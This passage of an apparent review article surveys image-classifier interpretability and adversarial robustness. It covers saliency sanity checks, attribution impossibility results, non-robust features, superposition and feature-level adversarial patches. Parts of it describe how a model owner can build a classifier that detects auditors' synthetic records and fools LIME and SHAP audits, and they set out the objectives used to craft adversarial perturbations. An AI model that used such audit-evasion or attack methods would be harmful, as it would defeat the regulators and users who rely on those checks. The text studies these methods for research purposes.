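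The attack assumes that the owner knows which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues think this is realistic because regulators often publish their tests. Starting the search from a randomly disturbed record shrank the advantage from about 20 times to 1.2 times. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller network also helped, but using a quarter of the parameters lowered the network's accuracy from 80% to about 72%.

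### Scrambling the weights

Some saliency maps look convincing even though they depend very little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until none of the learned weights remained. At each stage they compared the new maps with the originals. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images, so if a map reflects the real link between images and labels, it should differ from the map for a network trained on the correct labels.

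The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer's activations, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU, barely changed even when all the weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector.

The result for integrated gradients depends on how the maps are compared. A viewer could still make out a bird after the researchers had randomised many of the model's layers, because the method multiplies the slopes by the pixel values, which keep the bird's outline. But the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings fell to zero almost immediately if the rankings distinguished positive credit from negative.

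Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed part of the result to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so even a random network may respond mostly to the digit, which is also what a correct map should highlight. They built tasks in which the correct map would differ from what a random network responds to. In one, each picture placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one. Its maps can therefore depend on what a network has learned, which the test on ordinary pictures had not shown.

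Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the test to rank methods. Guided backpropagation did badly on it, but did much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients on a deletion test that blurred the highlighted regions. They gave two reasons for the conflict:

- Noise scores well. The usual similarity measure is close to zero for two unrelated random maps, so a method can do well on the test because its maps are noisy.
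- Randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the whole network ignores it whatever weights sit above them, and an accurate map should keep showing that.

The second reason can't explain why guided backpropagation barely changed when no learned layers were left. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation can, because it applies to completely random networks. The test is therefore useful as a warning when a map stays the same, but a change doesn't show that the map is faithful.

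Researchers still test explanations by randomising a model's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of a picture contributes to the classification. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the weights, and they took this as a sign that the model relies on the highlighted regions. Binder and colleagues' first objection applies, since noisy maps would have changed too.

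### What an attribution cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proved that a class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients can fail at the common task of using a feature's credit to work out what would happen if that feature changed a little.

Comparing three models made of straight lines, each with one input x, shows the problem. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1.

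| Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 0.5 | Output at x = 1 | Credit to x | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |

Because of completeness, the credit is 1 in all three cases, so the credit alone does not show whether raising x would help, hurt or do nothing. The plain gradient is 1, −2 and 0, which is correct each time. The third model resembles Sundararajan and colleagues' example of an input that the gradient misses, but the two methods measure different things.

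The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The method satisfies completeness. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.
- The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones that bend freely between the input and the baseline. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the small range of changes that the user cares about.

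Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. Someone who ignores the model and guesses "rises" 70% of the time will be correct for 70% of rising models and 30% of falling ones, and these two rates add up to 100%. Under these assumptions, no method of interpreting the credits guarantees a higher total for every model the user might face. The same limit applies to deciding whether a model responds to a feature at all.

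The theorem is about the worst case, so a user might still do well on the models that training tends to produce. Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on eight standard datasets of tables and images and found that they could also fail on average. The theorem doesn't cover linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer, or the plain gradient when the change in the input is infinitely small. It also doesn't rule out methods that use more information about the model or the data.

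Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that misread Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. A feature can have a Shapley value of zero and still strongly affect the output, for example if the output is the same at the input and the baseline but varies between them.

### Readable models, repairs and narrower claims

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining opaque models perpetuates bad practice and could cause serious harm. She proposes using models that people can understand directly and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) restates the argument and limits it to high-stakes decisions, where even one error may be unacceptable. It argues that such decisions probably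 never need an opaque model, and criticizes most developers for never trying to build an interpretable one.

The attacks on LIME and SHAP support Rudin's argument for interpretable models. If a bank had to use a short scoring table, a regulator could read it and see whether it included race, and the bank could not hide a detector for artificial records in it.

However, Slack and colleagues cite earlier work showing that bias is hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, because other columns can stand in for race. A readable model can also fail on adversarial inputs, as the linear classifier of 3s and 7s did. Rudin's proposal is most convincing for tables with a few meaningful columns, and it doesn't help someone who has to examine an opaque model already in use.

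Other researchers have tried to repair the explanations. Dombrowski and colleagues used smoothing to recover the original maps from manipulated images. They also attacked the smoothed explanations directly and found them much harder to manipulate. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits using images altered to disturb its maps. This made the maps much more stable and had little effect on accuracy, although digits are an easy case. Both repairs protect against altered inputs, but neither was designed to stop an owner who builds a deceptive model.

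*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS attack to test combinations of LIME and SHAP against deceptive owners. Some combinations detected the bias substantially better than the original methods. This fits the earlier finding that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. The improvement may not last, because an owner who expected the combination could train the attack's detector on the artificial records from both methods.

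Defending against attackers would not remove every difference between explanations. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that changing how distance between data points is measured can change a classifier's explanations even when its performance stays similar. The paper recommends that researchers report how they measure distance and check whether an explanation depends on it.

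Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out about a model, then running it many times to find out. To learn whether an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark, a tester can change the watermark on many images and record the outputs. DeGrave and colleagues ran this kind of test when they shifted the colours in skin images. The result supports a narrow claim that another person can check, such as "adding this watermark raises the predicted risk on these images". This method requires more model runs than computing a single gradient, and its results do not cover changes that nobody tried.

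Slack and colleagues' trick can also defeat direct tests. An auditor who changes only the race column may create records that no real person would have, and a dishonest owner could build a model that detects these records and returns harmless predictions for them. The auditor can avoid this by comparing real applicants who differ in race but are otherwise similar, but may not find many such pairs.

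## Why imperceptible changes fool a network

The attack on the 1,000-input linear classifier moves the score a long way because each small change follows the sign of its weight, so the changes add up. This doesn't explain why training produces weights whose pattern means nothing to people, or why a perturbation computed on one network so often fools another. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace both facts to predictive patterns in the training data that people cannot see. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, suggested a cause inside the network: it represents more learned features than a layer has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

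### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any rule that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture looks. They scale each rule so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed perturbation:

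average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

for some γ above zero. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. It predicts the label in the data, but a very small perturbation can reverse it.

Suppose cat and dog pictures differ in a scattered pattern of 1,000 pixels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, half of these pixels are on average 0.02 brighter than usual in cat pictures and 0.02 darker in dog pictures, and the other half do the opposite. Each pixel also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so guessing from one pixel is right only 54% of the time. But if a classifier adds up the first half and subtracts the second, cats score about +20 and dogs about −20, with a standard deviation of about 6, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who darkens each pixel in the first half by 0.05 and brightens each pixel in the second half by the same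 amount lowers the score by 50, so a typical cat drops from +20 to −30.

A pattern that nobody would notice in a photograph can predict the label very well. Ordinary training rewards a network for predicting labels and doesn't favor ears or tails over any other equally predictive pattern. Two networks trained on the same kind of data will probably learn similar patterns, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

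### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

The cat and dog pattern is made up. To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the perturbations could teach a network anything correct. They took each picture x, chose a target class t, and searched for a nearby picture x′ that minimises

L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss of an ordinary trained classifier. They then stored x′ with the label t. To a person, the result is a picture of a dog labelled "cat".

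They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly when they had chosen the target classes at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. Its training set contained no clean pictures, and the visible objects in it had almost nothing to do with the labels.

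One objection is that the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Goh found limited evidence of such leakage in a 2019 comment on the paper. A second version of the experiment guards against it, because the researchers assigned targets by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes from this set would call every clean dog a cat. The trained network still classified 43.7% of clean pictures correctly, so the invisible patterns often outweighed visible ones that consistently indicated the wrong answer.

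This is good evidence that attacks on ordinary classifiers tend to add patterns that really predict the target class. But the result is an average over a whole training set, so it doesn't show that every successful perturbation contains such a pattern.

### Adversarial training

If ordinary training rewards any useful pattern, a developer who wants a robust network has to penalise the non-robust ones. Adversarial training does this by replacing each training example with the worst version of it that an attack can find:

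minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each batch of pictures, the training program runs an attack, usually projected gradient descent, against the current network. It then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, keeping their correct labels. With a seven-step attack, each adjustment takes about eight times as many passes through the network as in ordinary training. Relying on a pattern that the attack can reverse now raises the loss, so the network learns not to use it. Robust networks are less accurate on unaltered pictures, which fits this account, because they no longer use some patterns that helped classify those pictures.

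Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each picture x, they recorded the activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then changed the pixels of an unrelated picture until it produced similar activations, and gave it x's label. The new picture contained the features that the adversarially trained network relied on to recognise x. Everything else in it came from the unrelated picture and didn't predict the label. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was accurate on normal test pictures and substantially resistant to attacks.

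When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network's activations, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture, so the pictures did not simply encode the first network's weights.

Adversarial training also makes a network easier to interpret. An ordinary network's gradient with respect to the pixels often looks like noise, but a robust network's gradient follows shapes that mean something to people, according to work reviewed in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Engstrom and colleagues in which individual units of robust networks corresponded to concepts that people understand.

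Ilyas and colleagues would expect this when a network stops using patterns that people can't see. Their view also implies that a noisy attribution map of an ordinary network may be accurate. Tidying the map to look sensible could hide patterns that the network relies on, so they argue that explanations that are both readable and faithful require changing how the network is trained.

### Perturbations without a useful pattern

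Nakkiran, in another 2019 response, showed that some perturbations carry no useful pattern. He searched for perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained the same way. Those he found rarely fooled the others, and networks trained on them did not learn to classify clean pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such inputs "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

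Ilyas and colleagues accept the counterexample. They reply that they never ruled out other causes, and that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use. This reply is sound, but it is weaker than the claim in their paper's title. Nakkiran also had to add a special condition to his search. Ordinary attacks have no such condition, and their perturbations often transfer to other networks, so these attacks probably don't usually find blind spots of a single network.

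### Other ways of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, raise the more serious objection that Ilyas and colleagues judged how useful a pattern was only by training networks to predict labels. A pattern could be useful for that purpose and still carry little information about what is in the picture. For example, the patch in a planted trojan is meaningless but can predict a label perfectly.

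Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the activation-matching procedure and trained networks on each version in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels at that stage:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same picture.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
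- Diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached when the network had learned from normal pictures. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust pictures and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. The contrast was similar on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Non-robust pictures gave a ratio of 0.645 with label training but 0.141 with diffusion training, while robust pictures gave 0.880 and 0.861. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

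This conclusion is tentative because the non-robust pictures came from a network trained with labels and therefore contained whatever that kind of network responds to. A network trained to fill in patches may respond to other faint patterns in the same photographs. The experiment still shows that "useful" depends on the training method. This weakens the explanation of transfer, because training two networks on the same data isn't enough to give them the same weaknesses.

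Li and colleagues also question the other half of the argument. Networks trained in the other three ways on the "robust" pictures were barely robust, and even the network trained with labels did less well against AutoAttack. Cleaning the data therefore can't fully fix the problem, and they conclude that the model contributes to the vulnerability too.

Non-robust features may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are entangled with robust features. A small pattern that looks meaningless by itself may tend to appear with a visible feature. The paper distinguishes these patterns from dataset artefacts that are independent of any robust feature. If entangled patterns are common, a person might be able to interpret a non-robust feature by finding the visible feature it tends to appear with.

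### Human sensitivity to perturbations

If perturbations contain patterns characteristic of the target class, people might respond to them slightly even though they still recognise the original object. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*. They showed people two differently perturbed versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither showed a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

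The researchers think the effect comes from statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to. That counts against the idea that perturbations exploit only accidents of one network's weights. But the people had to choose one of two pictures, so even a very weak impression could determine their choice. A person who picks the slightly more cat-like vase of flowers still knows it is a vase, whereas a classifier may label it "cat" with high confidence. The experiment suggests that people and networks share some sensitivity, but it doesn't explain why that sensitivity is so much stronger in networks.

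### Superposition and interference

The superposition account starts from the way a layer represents learned features. Suppose the layer's activations h are a sum of feature directions vᵢ, each of length one and multiplied by the feature's strength aᵢ. If the network reads feature j by measuring how far h lies along vⱼ, it gets

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the feature's true strength and the sum is interference. If all the directions were at right angles, every product vⱼ · vᵢ would be zero. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 such directions, so if it represents 100 features some of them have to overlap.

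Interference is usually harmless because only a few features are active at a time. Suppose 50 features each overlap the target feature by 0.1. If three of them are active with a strength of 1, they add 0.3 to the target's reading. A network can learn to ignore this by subtracting 0.4 before the zeroing step. But an attacker who pushes all 50 by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which exceeds the 0.4 subtracted. Each push is small, and ordinary data would almost never produce all 50 together.

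This is the same arithmetic as the attack on the linear classifier, with overlaps in place of weights. The strength of the attack depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. If every feature has its own input and the attacker may change each input by 0.1, changing the target's own input adds 0.1, and changing the other 50 as well raises the total to 0.6. If the limit instead applies to the straight-line length of the whole change, the best attack gains only about 22% more than changing the target's input alone. Many small overlaps therefore matter most when an attacker can change every input a little, as in the usual attacks on images.

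The account also explains why perturbations look like noise. Most of the features that the attacker pushes are unrelated to the target, but their directions happen to overlap with the target's.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They limited the perturbation to a tenth of the average input's length. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. However, Elhage and colleagues increased superposition by making the features rarer in the data, so the data changed along with the network. An attacker also had more represented features to exploit.

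### Predicting the attack

Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which they could calculate the right answer even after an attack. Each input is a list of numbers, and each number is evidence for one class. The correct class is the one with the largest total evidence. The network compresses the list into m dimensions, then computes a score for each of k classes. When k is larger than m, the class directions have to overlap. An attack counts as successful only if the network's answer changes and the correct answer does not.

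In this network the best attack follows from a short calculation. Let E be the table of weights that compresses the input, and let w_s and w_t be the directions along which the network reads the original class s and the target class t. A perturbation δ moves the compressed activations by Eδ, which changes the target's lead over the original class by

(w_t − w_s) · Eδ.

For a perturbation of fixed length, this is largest when δ points along Eᵀ(w_t − w_s), where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of the table. In the trained networks, the inputs for each class pointed in roughly the same direction as the one the network used to read that class. The best change to an input for class i is therefore proportional to wᵢ · (w_t − w_s), which depends on how class i overlaps with classes s and t.

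In a two-dimensional example with three classes, w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), and the attacker wants to change an input's classification from class 1 to class 2. If w₃ points halfway between the other two, wᵢ · (w_t − w_s) is zero for class 3, so the attack doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If w₃ is (1, −1)/√2 instead, the product is −√2, and the attack lowers the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1. This would puzzle someone who saw only the perturbation, because class 3 is neither the source nor the target of the attack.

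Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions.

These high alignments are expected because the network is linear. Eᵀ(w_t − w_s) is the gradient of the target's lead, so an attack that follows gradients should find it whether or not the directions overlap. As Shi and colleagues point out, the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The alignment stayed just as high when the researchers added a zeroing step after the scores. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, it was lower for attacks that use only the network's outputs, at 0.79 for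 one method and 0.55 for another.

The better evidence comes from changing the amount of superposition. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network gave each class its own direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With more classes per dimension, accuracy under attack fell steeply.

| Width of the layer | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
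|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

(Accuracy with one class per dimension falls short of 100% presumably because this measure also counts errors on clean inputs and perturbations that changed the correct answer.)

In another test, the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. Together, these experiments are convincing evidence that superposition can cause adversarial vulnerability in a small network. They don't include a network of the same width that represents the same number of features without overlap, because such a network is geometrically impossible.

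### Why attacks transfer

The arrangement of the directions also offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the two have the same overlaps and the same best attacks. A perturbation that adds up in one network may cancel out in another that arranges its features differently.

Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to be active together. Features that are often active together interfere often, so training pushes their directions apart. The researchers then computed attacks on one network and tried them on another that differed only in its random seed, using 45 pairs of networks for each condition.

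| Inputs active together in the data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None (all independent) | 5% |
| Inputs of paired classes | 33% |
| Inputs of neighbouring classes, arranged in a ring | 98% |

With independent inputs, any arrangement that separated the classes worked, and each network learned a different one. The ring almost completely determined the order of the directions. Real classifiers seem to fall between these two cases, since attacks computed on a copy of Mądry and colleagues' photograph network worked less well than attacks computed on the network itself.

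The result partly supports Ilyas and colleagues, because the data determined which attacks transferred. But the data did so by shaping how the networks arranged their features. If different training methods lead to different arrangements, this could help explain why attacks hardly transfer between networks trained on the same photographs by different methods.

### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

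Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, image classifiers with the same basic design as most language models. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and attacked each network with changes of at most 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. In one example, the perturbation made the network classify a truck as a "car", and it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship".

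They measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects. For each attack, and for each class i other than the original and target classes, they compared the overlap wᵢ · (w_t − w_s) with how far the perturbation pushed the pixels towards class i. The table gives the results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
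|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations show that interference shapes these attacks when the layer is narrow, but the last column is harder to reconcile with interference being the main cause of the failures. Average overlap falls to a fifth of its starting value, yet accuracy under attack rises by only about two percentage points. The network with the most overlap is even slightly more robust relative to its accuracy without an attack. It still gets 20% of the pictures it normally classifies correctly right under attack, compared with 15% for the network with the least overlap.

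Stevinson and colleagues instead argue that adversarial vulnerability is not simply a result of limited capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures rose with the width of the layer, from 50.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy under attack did not. The inference is fair, but it does not explain what causes the failures in the widest network. Features may interfere in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure, or the cause may be something else.

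The correlation can also arise without a built-in narrow layer. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, makes a network use fewer dimensions. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions that captured 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But the shared arrangement disappeared when the researchers started from a network already trained on millions of other photographs. The resulting networks were close to 100% accurate, and the order of their class directions varied at random from run to run. The researchers suggest that their other networks had similar arrangements because those networks had trouble distinguishing the same pairs of classes. If so, the class directions of very accurate classifiers may do little to explain why attacks transfer between them.

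### Changing robustness and measuring superposition

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. In the training data, the features ranged from always active to active 10% of the time. As features became rarer, the networks represented more of them per dimension, and attacks damaged the reconstruction more. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs along the same line.

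They then trained the networks again, with half of the loss coming from attacked inputs. At a given rarity, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. This helps with the problem in the original experiment, because here superposition changed while the underlying data stayed the same. Some robust networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

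Gorton and Lewis could not directly change or measure superposition in a real image classifier, so they studied versions of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, that other researchers had adversarially trained to different degrees. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and used the reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition, reasoning that a layer with more overlapping features is harder to reconstruct from a few. The error was lower in more robust networks.

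The experiment shows that adversarial training made the activations easier to reconstruct, but not that superposition had made the original network vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues' account could explain the same result, since a network that has given up non-robust features has fewer features to represent. Shi and colleagues also warn that other influences on reconstruction error have not been tested. They describe 2025 work by Bereska and colleagues that counted features differently and found that the number can rise as a network becomes more robust, depending on how hard the task is for a network of that size.

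Gorton and Lewis also counted how many sparse-autoencoder features were active. In ResNet18's last stage, projected gradient descent raised the average from 126 on clean pictures to 351, as the interference account predicts. The one-step sign attack raised it only to 128. They suggest that the stronger attack exploits interference that builds up over the layers, but the sign attack's small effect means that it may fool a network in some other way.

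### Whether both accounts can be true

Non-robust features can cause failures without superposition. The linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s failed under attack although it had no hidden layer in which features could overlap. Superposition can also cause failures that do not come from the data. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, attacks failed completely when the layer was wide enough and succeeded when it was too narrow. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and present it as an addition to existing explanations.

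Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that it may be the primary cause. In their interpretation of the experiment with wrongly labelled pictures, the perturbations activate interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves, so a network trained on the perturbations learns something useful. If so, the photographs need not contain any predictive pattern that people can't see. The argument is theoretical, and the 63.3% accuracy is consistent with both interpretations.

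The accounts disagree about where robustness comes from. Ilyas and colleagues argue that whether a pattern is robust depends on the data and the changes an attacker may make. On Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it a separate direction and brittle in one that makes it share a direction with other features. Giving a network more room for features while keeping the data the same could help distinguish the two accounts. Huang and colleagues reported in 2022 that deep, narrow networks tend to be more robust than shallow, wide ones, which seems to count against the superposition account if narrow layers have to pack features more tightly. But a deep network can spread its features over more layers, so it may have no more superposition overall.

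The answer affects what it takes to make a network robust. If interference is the main cause, a robust network has to represent fewer features or use more dimensions, and making networks robust would largely involve the same work as making them interpretable. If non-robust features are the main cause, adding dimensions alone won't help, because the network will still learn any faint pattern that predicts the label.

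Researchers still need to reduce interference in a full-sized network and then attack that network. A method for the first step may now exist. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping directions, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and trained the rest of the model to adapt to it. This reduced the overlap without lowering accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their aim was to edit one feature without disturbing others. When they replaced a feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model solved the same problem about Aquaman and still got 624. Researchers could attack models trained with and without the penalty to see whether less overlap makes them more robust, although a penalty in one layer would leave interference in the others.

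## Reading learned associations from visible adversarial features

The faint noise that makes a classifier label a panda "gibbon" shows little more than that the classifier can fail. People can't describe the noise, so they can't use it to predict which other pictures the network will get wrong. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) looked for attacks made of features that a person can describe. Some already exist in nature. The mimic octopus copies the bands of a sea snake but not its shape, and ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of the octopus "sea snake". This error suggests that bands may be enough to produce that label, which researchers can test with pictures of other banded animals.

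An attack can be easy to see but hard to describe. In a 2017 demonstration, a printed sticker on a table changed the output of VGG-16, another image classifier, from "banana" (97% confidence) to "toaster" (99%). An attacker makes a sticker like this by optimising its pixels directly. When Casper and colleagues used this method to make a patch that would get bees classified as flies, the patch contained fine-grained patterns but no coherent objects.

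### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation is an older way of producing describable pictures from a network. It uses the same kind of search as an attack, but without an original photograph to stay close to. A program starts from a meaningless image, computes how each pixel affects the activation of a chosen unit, changes the pixels to raise that activation, and repeats. The target can also be the score for a class, or a direction v in a layer's activations. For a direction, the program usually maximises h · v, where h is the list of that layer's activations for the image. The program also shifts or rotates the image between steps, so only patterns that survive these changes remain.

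Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, changed the objective to

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ,

which favours activations that point the same way as v. Suppose v is (1, 0). An image with activations (3, 4) has a product of 3, and an image with activations (2, 0) has a product of 2, so the usual objective prefers the first image even though most of its activation lies along another direction. With n = 1, the new objective gives the images 1.8 and 2, and prefers the second.

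Visualising one direction at a time doesn't show which of the many directions are worth looking at. Carter and colleagues ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and made a picture of each average. They also estimated how much each average raised the score for every class, by multiplying the activations by the gradient of that score. The map of a middle layer had regions for fur, water, fruit, people and printed text.

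### A baseball and a grey whale

The maps are most useful for comparing two similar classes. Carter and colleagues found a picture that looked like a baseball's red stitching among the activations that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale". The network seemed to use one detector both for stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should make the network more likely to classify it as a shark. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball".

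A natural object that causes a predicted error is much better evidence than a suggestive picture, because the prediction could have failed. The researchers made similar predictions for other pairs. The network seemed to recognise a scuba diver's air tank with detectors for steam locomotives, and it associated noodles more with woks than with frying pans. The noodles had a weaker effect, as their position on the map had suggested.

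Carter and colleagues tried ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. About two in five photographs switched to the class the researchers had predicted, or one in two when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. They also pasted in patches of random noise to check that the objects were not simply hiding the original animal. They tested only one network, and many comparisons between classes yielded no working patch. Patches optimised directly against a network succeed far more often, but a person can't read the network's learned associations from them.

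### Attacking through an image generator

Carter and colleagues' maps show what the network associates with each class in general. Casper and colleagues wanted to find what would make a network misclassify a particular kind of picture as a particular wrong class. They used BigGAN, a generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture through a series of layers, and optimised a change δ to the activations inside it. Because the generator was trained on photographs, the adversarial features it produces tend to contain recognisable shapes and textures.

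The attacks took three forms. A patch is a generated square that the program pastes into a photograph, covering a sixteenth of the image. A region attack changes the generator's activations at one position, which alters part of a generated picture. To make a generalised patch, the program cuts out the part that a region attack altered most, whatever its shape, and pastes it elsewhere. Of the three, patches generally worked best.

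The search looks for the δ that minimises

average over x, t and l of [ L(C(A), y) + R(A) ].

A is the finished picture, built from a source picture x, a random transformation t such as a rotation or blur, and a random position l for the patch. C is the classifier under attack, y is the wrong class the attacker wants, and L is the usual loss, with y as the label. The average forces one δ to work on many pictures and in many positions, so an attack that depended on the exact pixels of one photograph would fail.

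R penalises patches that would be hard to learn from. In its basic form, it penalises only sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. This discourages noise but leaves another problem: the easiest way to make a network answer "fly" may be to draw a fly, which would reveal nothing new. The researchers therefore added three "disguise" terms:

R(A) = λ₁ V(A) + λ₂ F(P) + λ₃ H(P) − λ₄ L(C′(P), y).

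P is the patch, enlarged to fill a whole picture, and the λs set how much each term counts.

- V is the penalty for sharp differences between pixels.
- F is high when a discriminator, like the one in the dermatology audit, recognises the patch as generated.
- H is the entropy of the probabilities that a classifier C′ gives the patch. It is zero when C′ is certain of one class and highest when C′ finds all classes equally likely, so this term favours patches that look like one definite thing.
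- The last term rewards patches that C′ would not label as the target class.

The formula doesn't specify what the patch should look like instead, so the search determines its appearance. The researchers used adversarially trained classifiers for C′ because these produced patches that were easier to interpret.

### Seven versions of the attack

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the patch attack.

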